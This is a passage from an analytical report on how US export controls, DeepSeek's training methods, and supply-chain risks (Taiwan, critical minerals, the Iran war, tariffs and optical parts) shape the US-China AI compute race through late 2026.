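Chinese designers could also try to have their chips made abroad. In October 2024, the research firm TechInsights found a part made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC inside a Huawei AI chip. Three months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out new checks for chip factories and the companies that package their chips.

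### Reversals over the H20 and H200

In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped AI chip sales to most of the world. Each capped country could have received chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million through 2027, equivalent to nearly 50,000 H100s, while 18 allied destinations would have had no cap, according to Khaleej Times' *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*. Nvidia objected that the rule risked "squandering America's hard-won technological advantage", as Semafor's *US announces new controls on artificial intelligence* (2025) reported. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

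Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed direction several times. In April 2025, his administration stopped exports of Nvidia's H20. It let them resume that summer, and Nvidia agreed to give the American government 15% of the revenue, but Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the chip. In December, Trump said Nvidia could sell China the H200, which is about six times as powerful as the H20. The government would take 25% of the proceeds, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026).

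Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China* reported that a Commerce Department official testified in February 2026 that, as far as he knew, the department had not yet approved any H200 sales to China. Beijing had meanwhile told its companies to buy the chip only in "special circumstances". By May the department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the department's export-control bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. Even so, Kessler told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal".

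In August the Financial Times reported that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, a tenth of what Washington had cleared them to buy. According to The Standard's *Nvidia H200 chips reach China in small shipments, FT reports*, Beijing wanted the companies to keep most of the chips outside mainland China so that domestic chipmakers could grow. By then, Beijing restricted H200s in mainland China more tightly than Washington did. Any estimate of how much American controls hurt China should exclude the chips that China itself turned away.

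### The November 2026 rule

On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a rule on renting computing power. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know it will give a company based in China more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) of computing. The rule also covers companies with a Chinese parent, and companies from Macau and a list of other restricted countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

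The rule also covers chips already in place, so a foreign data centre that starts renting that much computing to a Chinese company must get a licence even if its chips arrived legally. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), and operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Computing that serves only a commercial recommender system, such as a shopping site's product suggestions, is exempt if the parties file details with the bureau.

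A separate part of the rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the customer is. The bureau sees a high risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt as long as the bureau receives the required monthly reports. Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. With these additions, about 45 countries are under such a requirement, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule.

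Much depends on how the bureau judges data-centre applications, which it will do case by case. Legal 500 notes that the bureau has not explained which factors will count. The rules still allow Chinese companies to lease data centres inside the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The threshold also counts only computing at one site or at linked sites, so a company could apparently stay below it by renting smaller blocks from several unconnected sites.

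### The case that controls slow China

The most detailed account of the shortage comes from a leaked transcript of remarks attributed to Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, at an investor meeting. The transcript circulated in China in July 2026, two months after the meeting, and DeepSeek has not confirmed it. In 凤凰网科技's condensed version, *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to 20,000 Nvidia H-generation chips, is 12 to 18 months behind the United States, and is trying to catch up using a twentieth of the compute.

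Liang also says talent is not the bottleneck. His company can support only models on the order of ten billion parameters, according to TechNews' *DeepSeek 創辦人梁文鋒放話華為一年就可擺脫輝達，美中差距只在算力* (2026). He must mean the parameters active at any moment, since DeepSeek's V3 already had 671 billion in total. A model with 800 billion active parameters would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest.

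Liang was raising money, which gave him a reason to blame a problem that money can solve. But he had said much the same in 2024, before DeepSeek was famous, when he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that money had never been the problem and that the ban on high-end chips was. DeepSeek's pricing is also consistent with a chip shortage. OKDiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* reports that the company is preparing surcharges for peak hours.

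#### Huawei's chips

In the transcript, Liang says that four of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips match one from Nvidia. OKDiario's *Nvidia sells one chip for every four Huawei ships* points out that he did not specify the task and that the comparison partly concerned products not yet on sale. The ratio is still plausible, because Huawei's published speed for the Ascend 950 is about 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, while a processor in Nvidia's GB300 systems manages about 4,500 trillion.

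Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 system will link up to 8,192 processors, compared with 72 in one of Nvidia's GB300 racks. China can supply the extra electricity, space and networking this requires, but it struggles to make the many additional chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly wanted 200,000 Ascend 950s and received 16,000, out of a total of about 750,000. If four Ascends equal one Nvidia chip, DeepSeek's share equals 4,000 Nvidia chips, and Huawei's total equals fewer than 190,000.

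Liang names production capacity as the bottleneck for domestic chips. This supports the controls on chipmaking more than the controls on chip sales, since Huawei's suppliers would need better lithography machines and more high-bandwidth memory to expand. The low estimate of Huawei's capacity in Anthropic's policy paper supports the same conclusion. However, both sources are weak, because Liang's remarks come from an unconfirmed transcript and Anthropic lobbies for tighter controls.

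China's own import policy also contributes to its chip shortage. Nvidia holds about 500,000 H200s, mainly for Chinese customers, according to a Financial Times report cited in Goel's *China allows limited Nvidia H200 shipments*. An H200 performs about twice as many eight-bit operations a second as an Ascend 950, so this idle stock has more raw processing power than the 750,000 Huawei chips combined. Beijing seems willing to accept a worse shortage now in exchange for a stronger chip industry later.

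### The case that controls redirect effort

Chinese developers can respond to a shortage by getting more from each chip, switching to domestic chips, or finding foreign chips some other way. DeepSeek is the best-known example of the first response.

#### How DeepSeek trained V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until late 2023. The work took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days with every chip running. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

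2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.58 million

The figure covers only the final training run, though many news reports treated it as the cost of creating V3. DeepSeek's technical report excludes earlier research and failed or preliminary experiments, and a figure based on rental prices also omits salaries and the cost of buying the chips. If each H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips alone would have cost about $61 million. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had also bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the controls began.

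The final run nevertheless took about one-eleventh as many chip-hours as the largest version of Llama 3.1. Meta had released that model five months earlier, after training it for 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s.

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means that it sends each piece of text through only a few of its many specialised parts. Just 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters work on any one token. Other companies already used this design, and V3's way of compressing the model's working memory came from DeepSeek's own V2. Several other methods were new, at least at this scale:

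- V3 did much of its arithmetic with eight-bit numbers instead of the usual sixteen. This saves memory and roughly doubles the speed of the calculation, but rounding errors can ruin the training, so DeepSeek kept the most sensitive steps at higher precision.
- A new schedule, called DualPipe, let chips exchange data while they were still calculating. The H800's slow links would otherwise have left them waiting.
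- V3 kept its experts evenly busy by adjusting how readily it sent work to each one. Earlier models had used a penalty during training, which could make the model worse.

DualPipe is the clearest evidence that the controls redirected research, because it addresses the weakness that Nvidia introduced to satisfy the 2022 rules. The other two would also help a developer with unlimited H100s.

#### How R1 learned to reason

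DeepSeek built R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, by training V3 further. It gave the model mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers and rewarded it for getting them right. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and DeepSeek scored each one against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model writes 16 answers, and 4 are right. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. Comparing answers within a group removes the need for the second large model that older methods used to estimate how good an answer was.

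DeepSeek had published this scoring method a year earlier, but the new work showed how much it could improve a model. A trial version called R1-Zero was trained with rewards, without first being trained on worked examples, and its score on a difficult school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI had released a reasoning model four months before R1 but kept its method secret, so other laboratories learned something from R1 that they could not easily have learned from OpenAI.

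DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 from its base model, V3, at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips. That figure excludes the cost of training V3.

#### Did scarcity cause the efficiency?

DeepSeek had a strong reason to save compute, but so does every AI company, and methods were improving everywhere. In a January 2025 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's V3 roughly matched American models 7 to 10 months older, at a cost in line with the normal yearly decline. He wanted tighter controls, so he had an interest in playing the achievement down. His main point is still sound, because a developer that reaches the same capability later should expect to pay less for it.

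Efficiency is also no substitute for compute in the long run. A method that halves the compute needed for training helps a company with few chips catch up, but a company with many chips can use it to train a better model. American laboratories could apply the methods in DeepSeek's papers on far larger clusters. By encouraging such methods, the controls may have inadvertently sped up capability growth at the frontier slightly.

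#### Newer models and domestic chips

The Chinese models of 2026 are stronger evidence than V3 that China is catching up. They include an upgraded V4 from DeepSeek and K3, which Moonshot released in July. Goel reports that K3 almost rivalled the best American models, and that Alibaba and Z.ai had models of similar ability.

These models are weaker evidence of efficiency than V3 is, because it is unclear which chips their developers used. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, said in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are barred from China. His claim, reported in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, remains unproven. If he is right, K3 is evidence of weak enforcement more than of clever engineering, and better enforcement could still slow its successors.

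Chinese chips are making progress too. Liang expects people to stop thinking of them as hard to use within a year. 張's *DeepSeek投資者交流會內容曝光 梁文鋒直指Nvidia護城河快速瓦解* reports that in the transcript he credits export controls, among other changes, with creating an opportunity for Chinese chipmakers, and that he thinks Huawei's large systems can fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 on performance and price. DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Ascend 950s, with a target of 2027.

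Most Chinese companies run finished models on domestic chips but still rely on Nvidia for training. V5 will be a much better test of the redirection argument than anything released in 2026. A frontier model trained on Huawei's chips would show that the controls had helped create a competitor to Nvidia, while a long delay would suggest that the chip shortage still limits the best-known Chinese laboratory.

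### Rented and diverted chips

Since 2022, data centres in South-East Asia have rented more and more computing to Chinese customers. This was generally legal, because the controls covered shipments of chips, not remote use of them. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

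The new threshold would restrict large training runs. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s with a combined TPP of about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. The 512 chips it used for R1's extra training total about 8 million, which would still be under the limit.

Diverting chips into China itself has been illegal throughout. The best-known allegations concern Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and built data centres across the region. American officials suspect it of diverting some of them to China. According to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that several agencies had wanted to put Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers, and Senator Maria Cantwell demanded to know why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning in May. Jensen Huang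 resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. The allegations remain unproven, and there is no reliable figure for how many chips the company might have diverted.

The affair also shows how diplomacy affects enforcement. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. As of July 2026, the department had not added a Chinese company to the Entity List since October, the longest such gap in more than a decade, according to Representative Gregory Meeks. It had held off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*,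 a Reuters article carried by AsiaOne. Although rivalry produced the controls, governments can trade them away to manage that rivalry.

### How far behind China is

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the frontier since January 2026. This is a reasonable stand-in for the gap between China and the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models and American companies keep their best models closed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, puts the lag on cybersecurity tasks at four to seven months. Epoch AI had earlier compared the two countries directly and estimated that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023.

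At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month gap equals a little under five points. Claude Fable 5.2 scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, so one American release can double the gap. Tuning to well-known tests may also inflate the Chinese models' scores.

Four months is surprisingly short for developers with so little compute. If two developers have equally good methods, the gap in time depends on how much more compute the leader has and how fast effective compute is growing:

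months behind = 12 × log(compute ratio) / log(yearly growth)

If the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer with a twentieth of the compute would be about 16 months behind, which agrees with Liang's own estimate of 12 to 18. A gap of four months would correspond to a compute ratio of only about 2 to 1. The remaining factor of nine must have some other explanation. Better methods, undisclosed Nvidia chips, training on the output of American models, and tests that overstate what the Chinese models can do could each account for part of it.

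The same formula gives a rough estimate of the November rule's potential effect. If China lost a quarter of its computing overnight, its developers would fall back by about a month and a half. The real effect could be larger if they rent abroad mainly to get the chips best suited to training, or smaller if they find other suppliers.

Nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls, so the short gap does not prove that they have failed, though critics often cite it as proof. If Chinese developers would otherwise have had a fifth of the leader's compute instead of a twentieth, the formula implies that the controls set them back about seven months, even if better methods later hid most of the delay. The delay would be smaller if the controls pushed DeepSeek to work harder on efficiency, as they might have, than it would have with all the chips it wanted. The short gap rules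 out only the strongest claim for the controls, that they would keep Chinese models far behind.

Test scores also don't measure the advantage of being able to run more copies of a model, which depends directly on chips. If two countries have equally good models but one has the compute to run ten times as many copies, that country can serve more customers and run more experiments for its next model. Chinese developers complain of compute shortages in both areas.

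### What the controls cost the United States

Nvidia once had 95% of the Chinese market for AI chips, but by early 2026 its share had fallen to zero. In its financial year to January 2025, the company made $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in China, including Hong Kong. When H20 exports were halted that April, Nvidia had to write off $4.5 billion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, estimated that the Chinese market could grow to $50 billion a year, though he was arguing for permission to sell there.

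Nvidia has easily absorbed the loss. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to October 2026, slightly more than double the figure a year earlier. Its forecast of $130 billion for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre computing chips in China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). At the October quarter's rate, even Huang's $50 billion would have added only about 11% to yearly sales.

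Export controls also hurt other countries. Analysts expect the November rule to slow data-centre investment in South-East Asia, above all in Malaysia, which gained most from building for Chinese customers. Beijing has promised "necessary measures" in response, and its controls on critical minerals give it a way to harm chipmakers everywhere.

Capability growth at the frontier depends more on where the chips go than on what Nvidia earns. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that demand for Nvidia's products still exceeds supply. Most of the chips Nvidia cannot sell in China therefore go to someone else, usually an American company. The controls then move compute from developers just behind the frontier to developers at it, which probably makes the best models improve a little faster. The idle H200s are an exception because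 nobody is using them.

Export controls now redirect chips to American buyers. If American demand fell, the controls would leave many more chips unsold, because China would be the obvious place to sell the surplus.

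## How conflict over Taiwan, minerals and energy could halt growth

Export controls limit which countries can get advanced chips. But a war or an embargo could leave every country short of them, because several steps in making an AI chip each depend on a single company or country.

### From raw material to data centre

An AI chip starts as a design, most often from Nvidia. In Taiwan, TSMC coats a wafer, a thin disc of very pure silicon, with light-sensitive chemicals. ASML's lithography machines print a pattern on the coating, other machines etch the pattern into the surface, and TSMC repeats the cycle dozens of times over three months or more. It then cuts the wafer into processors and joins them to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. Other companies, many of them Taiwanese, build the finished chips into servers. Data centres link the servers with copper cables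 and optical transceivers, small modules that turn electrical signals into light and back.

| Step | Leading supplier | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Refining gallium | China | 99% |
| Designing AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | more than half |
| Making silicon wafers | Shin-Etsu and SUMCO (Japan) | about half |
| Making extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
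| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% |
| Making high-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea) | about 80% |
| Making optical transceivers | Chinese companies | 66% |

The gallium share is a US Geological Survey estimate reported in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*. The transceiver share comes from Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft lobbies against potential ban on Chinese optical networking gear*, and the rest are common industry estimates.

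A large share gives a supplier less power if buyers have stocks or can find a substitute quickly. Roughly,

length of shortage = time until supply returns or a substitute is ready − time that stocks last

A factory with three months' supply of a metal would face a 21-month shortage if a new refinery took two years to build. A shortage of a few months delays data centres that companies have planned, while one that lasts for years could stop the world's computing capacity from growing.

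### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan as its own territory and has never ruled out taking it by force. A blockade could stop TSMC's chip production without damaging its equipment. Taiwan imports about 96% of its energy and makes nearly half of its electricity from imported gas. Its gas stocks would last two weeks at most. TSMC uses close to a tenth of the island's electricity and also needs a constant supply of foreign chemicals and spare parts.

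If a blockade ended within weeks, TSMC would probably lose the wafers it was working on and need some months to recover. An invasion could destroy the factories or scatter the engineers who run them. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that ASML and TSMC could disable the most advanced lithography machines remotely, so China might capture the factories and still be unable to use them.

Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated in 2021 that a year without Taiwan's contract chipmakers would cost the world's electronics companies $490 billion in revenue. They also estimated that replacing those chipmakers permanently would take at least three years and $350 billion. The revenue estimate now looks far too low, because Nvidia's sales alone were running at about $463 billion a year in the quarter to October 2026.

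Other estimates cover the whole economy. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, calculated in 2022 that a blockade of Taiwan would put more than $2 trillion of economic activity at risk, before counting any sanctions or military response. In January 2024 Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion, or 10% of world output, and a blockade 5%. These rough totals include lost trade and financial panic as well as missing chips. AI companies would need to raise money in the same damaged economy.

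TSMC's plants in Arizona have so far reduced the danger only slightly. The first began volume production in late 2024 and made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025. In January 2026 TSMC said it had finished construction of a second plant, which would start volume production in the second half of 2027, and was building a third. The company plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona and expects to eventually have about 30% of its most advanced capacity there.

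Packaging is another weakness. At the start of 2026, Nvidia processors made in Arizona still had to go to Taiwan to be joined to their memory. The American company Amkor is building a packaging plant in Arizona but does not expect to start production until 2028. Samsung and Intel can make advanced chips outside Taiwan, but moving a design to a different manufacturer usually takes more than a year of engineering.

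A war over Taiwan is therefore the clearest way conflict could halt the growth of computing for years. The danger should ease towards 2030 if the American plants open on time, though Taiwan's government wants TSMC to keep its newest technology in Taiwan.

### Minerals

China's power over minerals comes mostly from refining. China can refuse export licences for metals that few other countries process in quantity, and it has used this power in response to American chip controls.

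| Chinese measure | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium exports, August 2023 | in force |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, December 2024 | suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use exports to American military users, December 2024 | in force |
| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | in force |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | suspended until 10 January 2027 |

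Several of the 17 metals known as rare earths go into powerful magnets, which are used in the motors of chipmaking machines, hard disks and cooling fans. China's October 2025 controls covered five more rare earths. They also required foreign companies to get a Chinese licence for products in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of the value. Officials would review applications connected with advanced chips case by case. If strictly enforced, the licensing rule would have given Beijing a say over much of the world's chip production.

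The rule on foreign products never took effect. Trump and Xi agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and China suspended the October controls for a year. It also suspended its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 November 2026, as The Business Times' *China suspends ban on exports of gallium, germanium, antimony to US* reported.

On 24 November China extended the suspension of the ban by two months, having already done the same for the rare-earth controls. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund says the suspension covers only the restrictions aimed at the United States, because exporters everywhere still need licences. Zhou Mi, a Chinese trade researcher, called the extension a sign of goodwill in *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic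 metals*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times.

The first eleven months of China's ban on gallium and germanium exports to the United States are the best available test of how the ban could affect AI. Between December 2024 and November 2025, American companies could not legally buy these metals directly from China. Yet the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose from 142.7 to at least 150, and data-centre construction kept accelerating. In 2024 the US Geological Survey estimated that a complete ban on both metals would cost the American economy only $3.4 billion.

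AI processors are made mainly of silicon. Gallium and germanium go into some of the lasers, optical fibres and power electronics around them, usually in small amounts. American buyers could draw on stocks of these materials or buy them through other countries.

A complete cut-off of rare earths might hurt more, because many more industries use them and China refines about 90% of the world's supply. According to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* in November 2025, none of the new Western projects for gallium, germanium and antimony was expected to reach a useful scale within twelve months. Still, a mineral embargo would probably delay AI by months. The delay could last for years only if China also stopped other countries from reselling the metals and new refineries were slow to open.

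### The Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces, and shipping through the Strait of Hormuz collapsed. About a fifth of the world's oil normally passes through the strait.

Oil briefly returned to its pre-war price on 25 June, a week after the United States and Iran signed an interim agreement, according to The Straits Times' *Oil back to pre-war levels, as US reassures Gulf allies* (2026). North Sea crude then rose to a peak of $136 a barrel in October and fell to about $93 by mid-November, according to Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026). Gulf crude exports had recovered to 82% of their pre-war volume, although traffic through the Strait of Hormuz was still about 65% below normal.

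Exports recovered faster than traffic partly because about a third of the region's oil now leaves through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, according to *Strait of Hormuz Shipping Disruptions and Iran's Naval Tactics*, from the news aggregator HeadTopics. Some tankers also carry oil out through the strait and transfer it to other ships waiting in the Gulf of Oman.

#### Energy costs

High oil prices do little direct harm to American data centres, because oil generates less than 1% of the country's electricity. Data centre owners could bear even a large rise in electricity prices. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 million megawatt-hours, which would cost about $526 million at $60 per megawatt-hour. If the site cost $30 billion to build and equip and lasted five years, that would add $6 billion a year. Doubling the electricity price would therefore raise the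 total yearly cost by only about 8%.

Chipmakers in Asia were more exposed. Before the war, Qatar supplied about a third of Taiwan's liquefied gas and a similar share of the world's helium, which chip factories use to cool wafers. Any shortages that followed did not stop production, since Nvidia's revenue more than doubled over the year to October.

The war may do more damage through interest rates. Expensive fuel pushes up inflation, which makes central banks less willing to cut rates and keeps loans expensive for the many AI companies that borrow to build. In a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times on 25 November, Derek Halpenny of the Japanese bank MUFG said higher interest rates were the real problem undermining confidence in how companies finance AI. He did not blame the war for those rates, and American government borrowing is another possible cause.

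#### Gulf data centres

The war also damaged cloud data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and a nearby strike damaged another in Bahrain. A second site in Bahrain was damaged in April. As of September, more than six months after the first strikes, Amazon still could not restore its services in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and it had given up trying to recover customers' data in Bahrain, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026).

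Most construction in the region has continued. Tahir Gok, a digital infrastructure consultant, and other analysts told EnterpriseAM that work had not broadly stopped on more than $100 billion of major AI projects in the Gulf. Some projects have run late because the strait closed or because data-centre builders everywhere are competing for the same equipment.

The largest project is a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, led by the Emirati company G42. OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate its first phase, a $30 billion, one-gigawatt site called Stargate UAE. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video naming that site as a potential target. According to Reuters' sources in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (The Straits Times, 2026), officials are now likely to spread the rest of the campus across the country, put some of it underground and add air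 defences. G42 says work is going to plan, and its data-centre division expected to deliver the first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026.

New investment is less certain. Gok says the boards of several international developers have become more cautious about investing more in the Middle East. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace calls data centres "soft targets" that are expensive to protect. He opposed putting American AI data centres in the region even before the war. Microsoft, by contrast, announced in September that it would invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, though only $2 billion of that was new.

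Even if the Gulf lost all its planned AI sites, the best models would probably keep improving. The United States and China have received about 82% of the world's new AI compute since 2022, so the Gulf has received only part of the remaining 18%. Developers could build elsewhere if they could get enough electricity.

Gulf money matters to American AI too, because the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States. On HeadTopics' figures, Gulf producers exported about 80% of their usual crude in November at prices roughly 30% above pre-war levels:

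0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04

Their average crude income was therefore close to normal, before accounting for higher shipping and insurance costs. Income varied widely between countries, and Gulf governments also have to pay for repairs and defence. But the average gives little reason to expect them to withdraw from American AI for lack of oil revenue.

### Tariffs and optical parts

The United States can also hold back its own AI industry by making imports more expensive or banning them. On 25 November 2026, the Trump administration proposed new tariffs on 14 trading partners that it accuses of overproducing factory goods. Chinese goods would be charged an extra 20%, or 40% if the trade truce collapsed. The rate for Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the European Union would be at most 15%, according to The Korea Times' *US proposes tariffs over excess production* (2026). The tariffs cannot take effect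 until after a hearing on 25 January 2027.

The administration proposed tariff exemptions for semiconductors and other high-tech goods from Taiwan and South Korea. Economists quoted in Marketplace's *White House announces new tariffs on China, EU, and more* (2026) expect the new duties to have only modest effects on the economy because they largely replace ones the Supreme Court struck down in February.

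The exemptions make a large difference to the cost of a data centre. Suppose a $10 billion data centre uses $6 billion of chips and servers from Taiwan and South Korea and $1.5 billion of other imports, all subject to a 15% tariff unless exempt. If the chips and servers are exempt, the tariff adds $225 million, or about 2%. If they are not, it adds $1.125 billion, or about 11%. Either amount would make some projects less profitable without making chips unavailable.

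A ban on Chinese optical transceivers could do more harm. In August, Reuters reported that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must authorise such equipment before companies can import it, was drafting a ban on new Chinese models. Officials wanted the rule in force by the end of the year but said they might still change or abandon it. Officials fear that China could use the transceivers to steal data, install malware or shut down American networks.

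In *China, the FCC, and the Logic of Transceivers*, Quinn takes only the last of these dangers seriously. Cloud companies encrypt data before it reaches the transceiver, and a compromised module could not decode it or send it to China. The module could scramble the signal, but there is no confirmed public case of a hidden implant in commercial computing hardware.

The industry's main trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, warns that a ban could halt data-centre construction. John Miller, its general counsel, points out that AI chips would sit unused without transceivers to connect them. Only two American companies, Coherent and Lumentum, make the kind that data centres need, and they could not replace the Chinese supply quickly.

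The council represents companies that buy and make these parts, so it has reason to emphasise the danger. The draft would cover only new models, which suggests companies could keep importing those the FCC has already authorised. Operators can also use copper for short connections inside a rack. Tom's Hardware reports that one compromise under discussion would ban only Chinese modules that carry 3.2 terabits a second. Manufacturers do not expect to expand production of those modules until 2028, so American companies would have time to prepare.

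A sudden ban on all Chinese transceivers might delay large American projects by a year or more, but the compromise might hardly delay them. Either way, the United States would still depend on China for some materials. Transceiver lasers use indium phosphide. China is the largest producer of refined indium and has required licences to export indium phosphide since February 2025.

### Whether mutual dependence prevents escalation

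Some analysts argue that the United States and China will avoid the worst of these conflicts because each can badly hurt the other. China needs American chips and chip-design software, the United States needs Chinese minerals, and either country can expect swift retaliation if it cuts the other off.

In 2025 the United States and China twice escalated their trade conflict and then retreated. In April the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods to 145%, and China began requiring licences to export seven rare earths. They agreed a truce in May but soon accused each other of breaking it. The United States then restricted sales of chip-design software to China, and lifted the restrictions in July after China agreed to speed up rare-earth licences.

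The pattern repeated that autumn. At the end of September, the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted Chinese firms. China announced wider rare-earth controls on 9 October, and Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff. Within three weeks, he and Xi agreed to the Busan truce, under which each side suspended its newest measures. The United States also put off new tariffs on older types of Chinese chips until 2027, as Asia Financial's *US Delays Fresh Chip Tariffs Against China to Keep The Peace* reported.

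The new American rule on rented chips strained the truce again in November 2026. China threatened countermeasures, but Xi then gave Trump an unusually warm welcome in Shenzhen and extended the suspension of the mineral ban five days after their meeting. Ryan Hass of the Brookings Institution had predicted in The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) that China would want to prolong "this fragile stability". Trump helped Jensen Huang, who opposes strict chip controls, return as Nvidia's chief executive on 23 November.

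These episodes are good evidence that mutual dependence can shorten a trade conflict, but weaker evidence that it prevents one, because both governments escalated several times before compromising. The truce has also shortened, from a year to two months. According to NDTV, Zhu Feng of Nanjing University told reporters that summits would not change America's basic decision to compete with China. The Democrats who take control of Congress in January have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls.

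The United States and China are also trying to end the dependence on foreign supplies that discourages them from conflict. New chip plants in Arizona and gallium refineries outside China make the United States less vulnerable to a cut-off, and Huawei's progress does the same for China. Each country may become more willing to risk a conflict as it has less to lose from one. The danger could be greatest if one country becomes self-sufficient well before the other.

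China has a strong economic reason and a military reason to avoid a war over Taiwan, but these may not be enough to prevent one. Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war would cut China's output by 16.7% in the first year, compared with 6.7% for the United States. In a war game that CSIS ran 24 times and published in 2023, China usually failed to capture the island, though all sides suffered heavy losses and Taiwan's economy was devastated. But Chinese leaders see Taiwan as a question of sovereignty and might accept losses that they would never accept in a dispute over tariffs. Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 even though Europe was the biggest customer for its gas.

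The mutual dependence of the United States and China does not restrain other countries. When Iran attacked Amazon's data centres, it had no AI industry to protect and little trade with the United States to lose.

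## What the 2026 falls in Chinese and American AI shares show

If rivalry keeps money flowing into AI after investors lose confidence, some sign of it should have appeared in the second half of 2026. Chinese AI shares began to fall steeply in July, and American ones followed in October. Both governments had called AI vital to national power and now had to decide how much help to give.

### The Chinese fall

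The STAR50 index tracks 50 large companies on the Shanghai exchange's technology board, many of them in AI and semiconductors. By 26 October it had fallen 40% in less than four months, wiping out about $480 billion, according to a Reuters report carried by NDTV. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies in all industries, was down about 20% from its June high.

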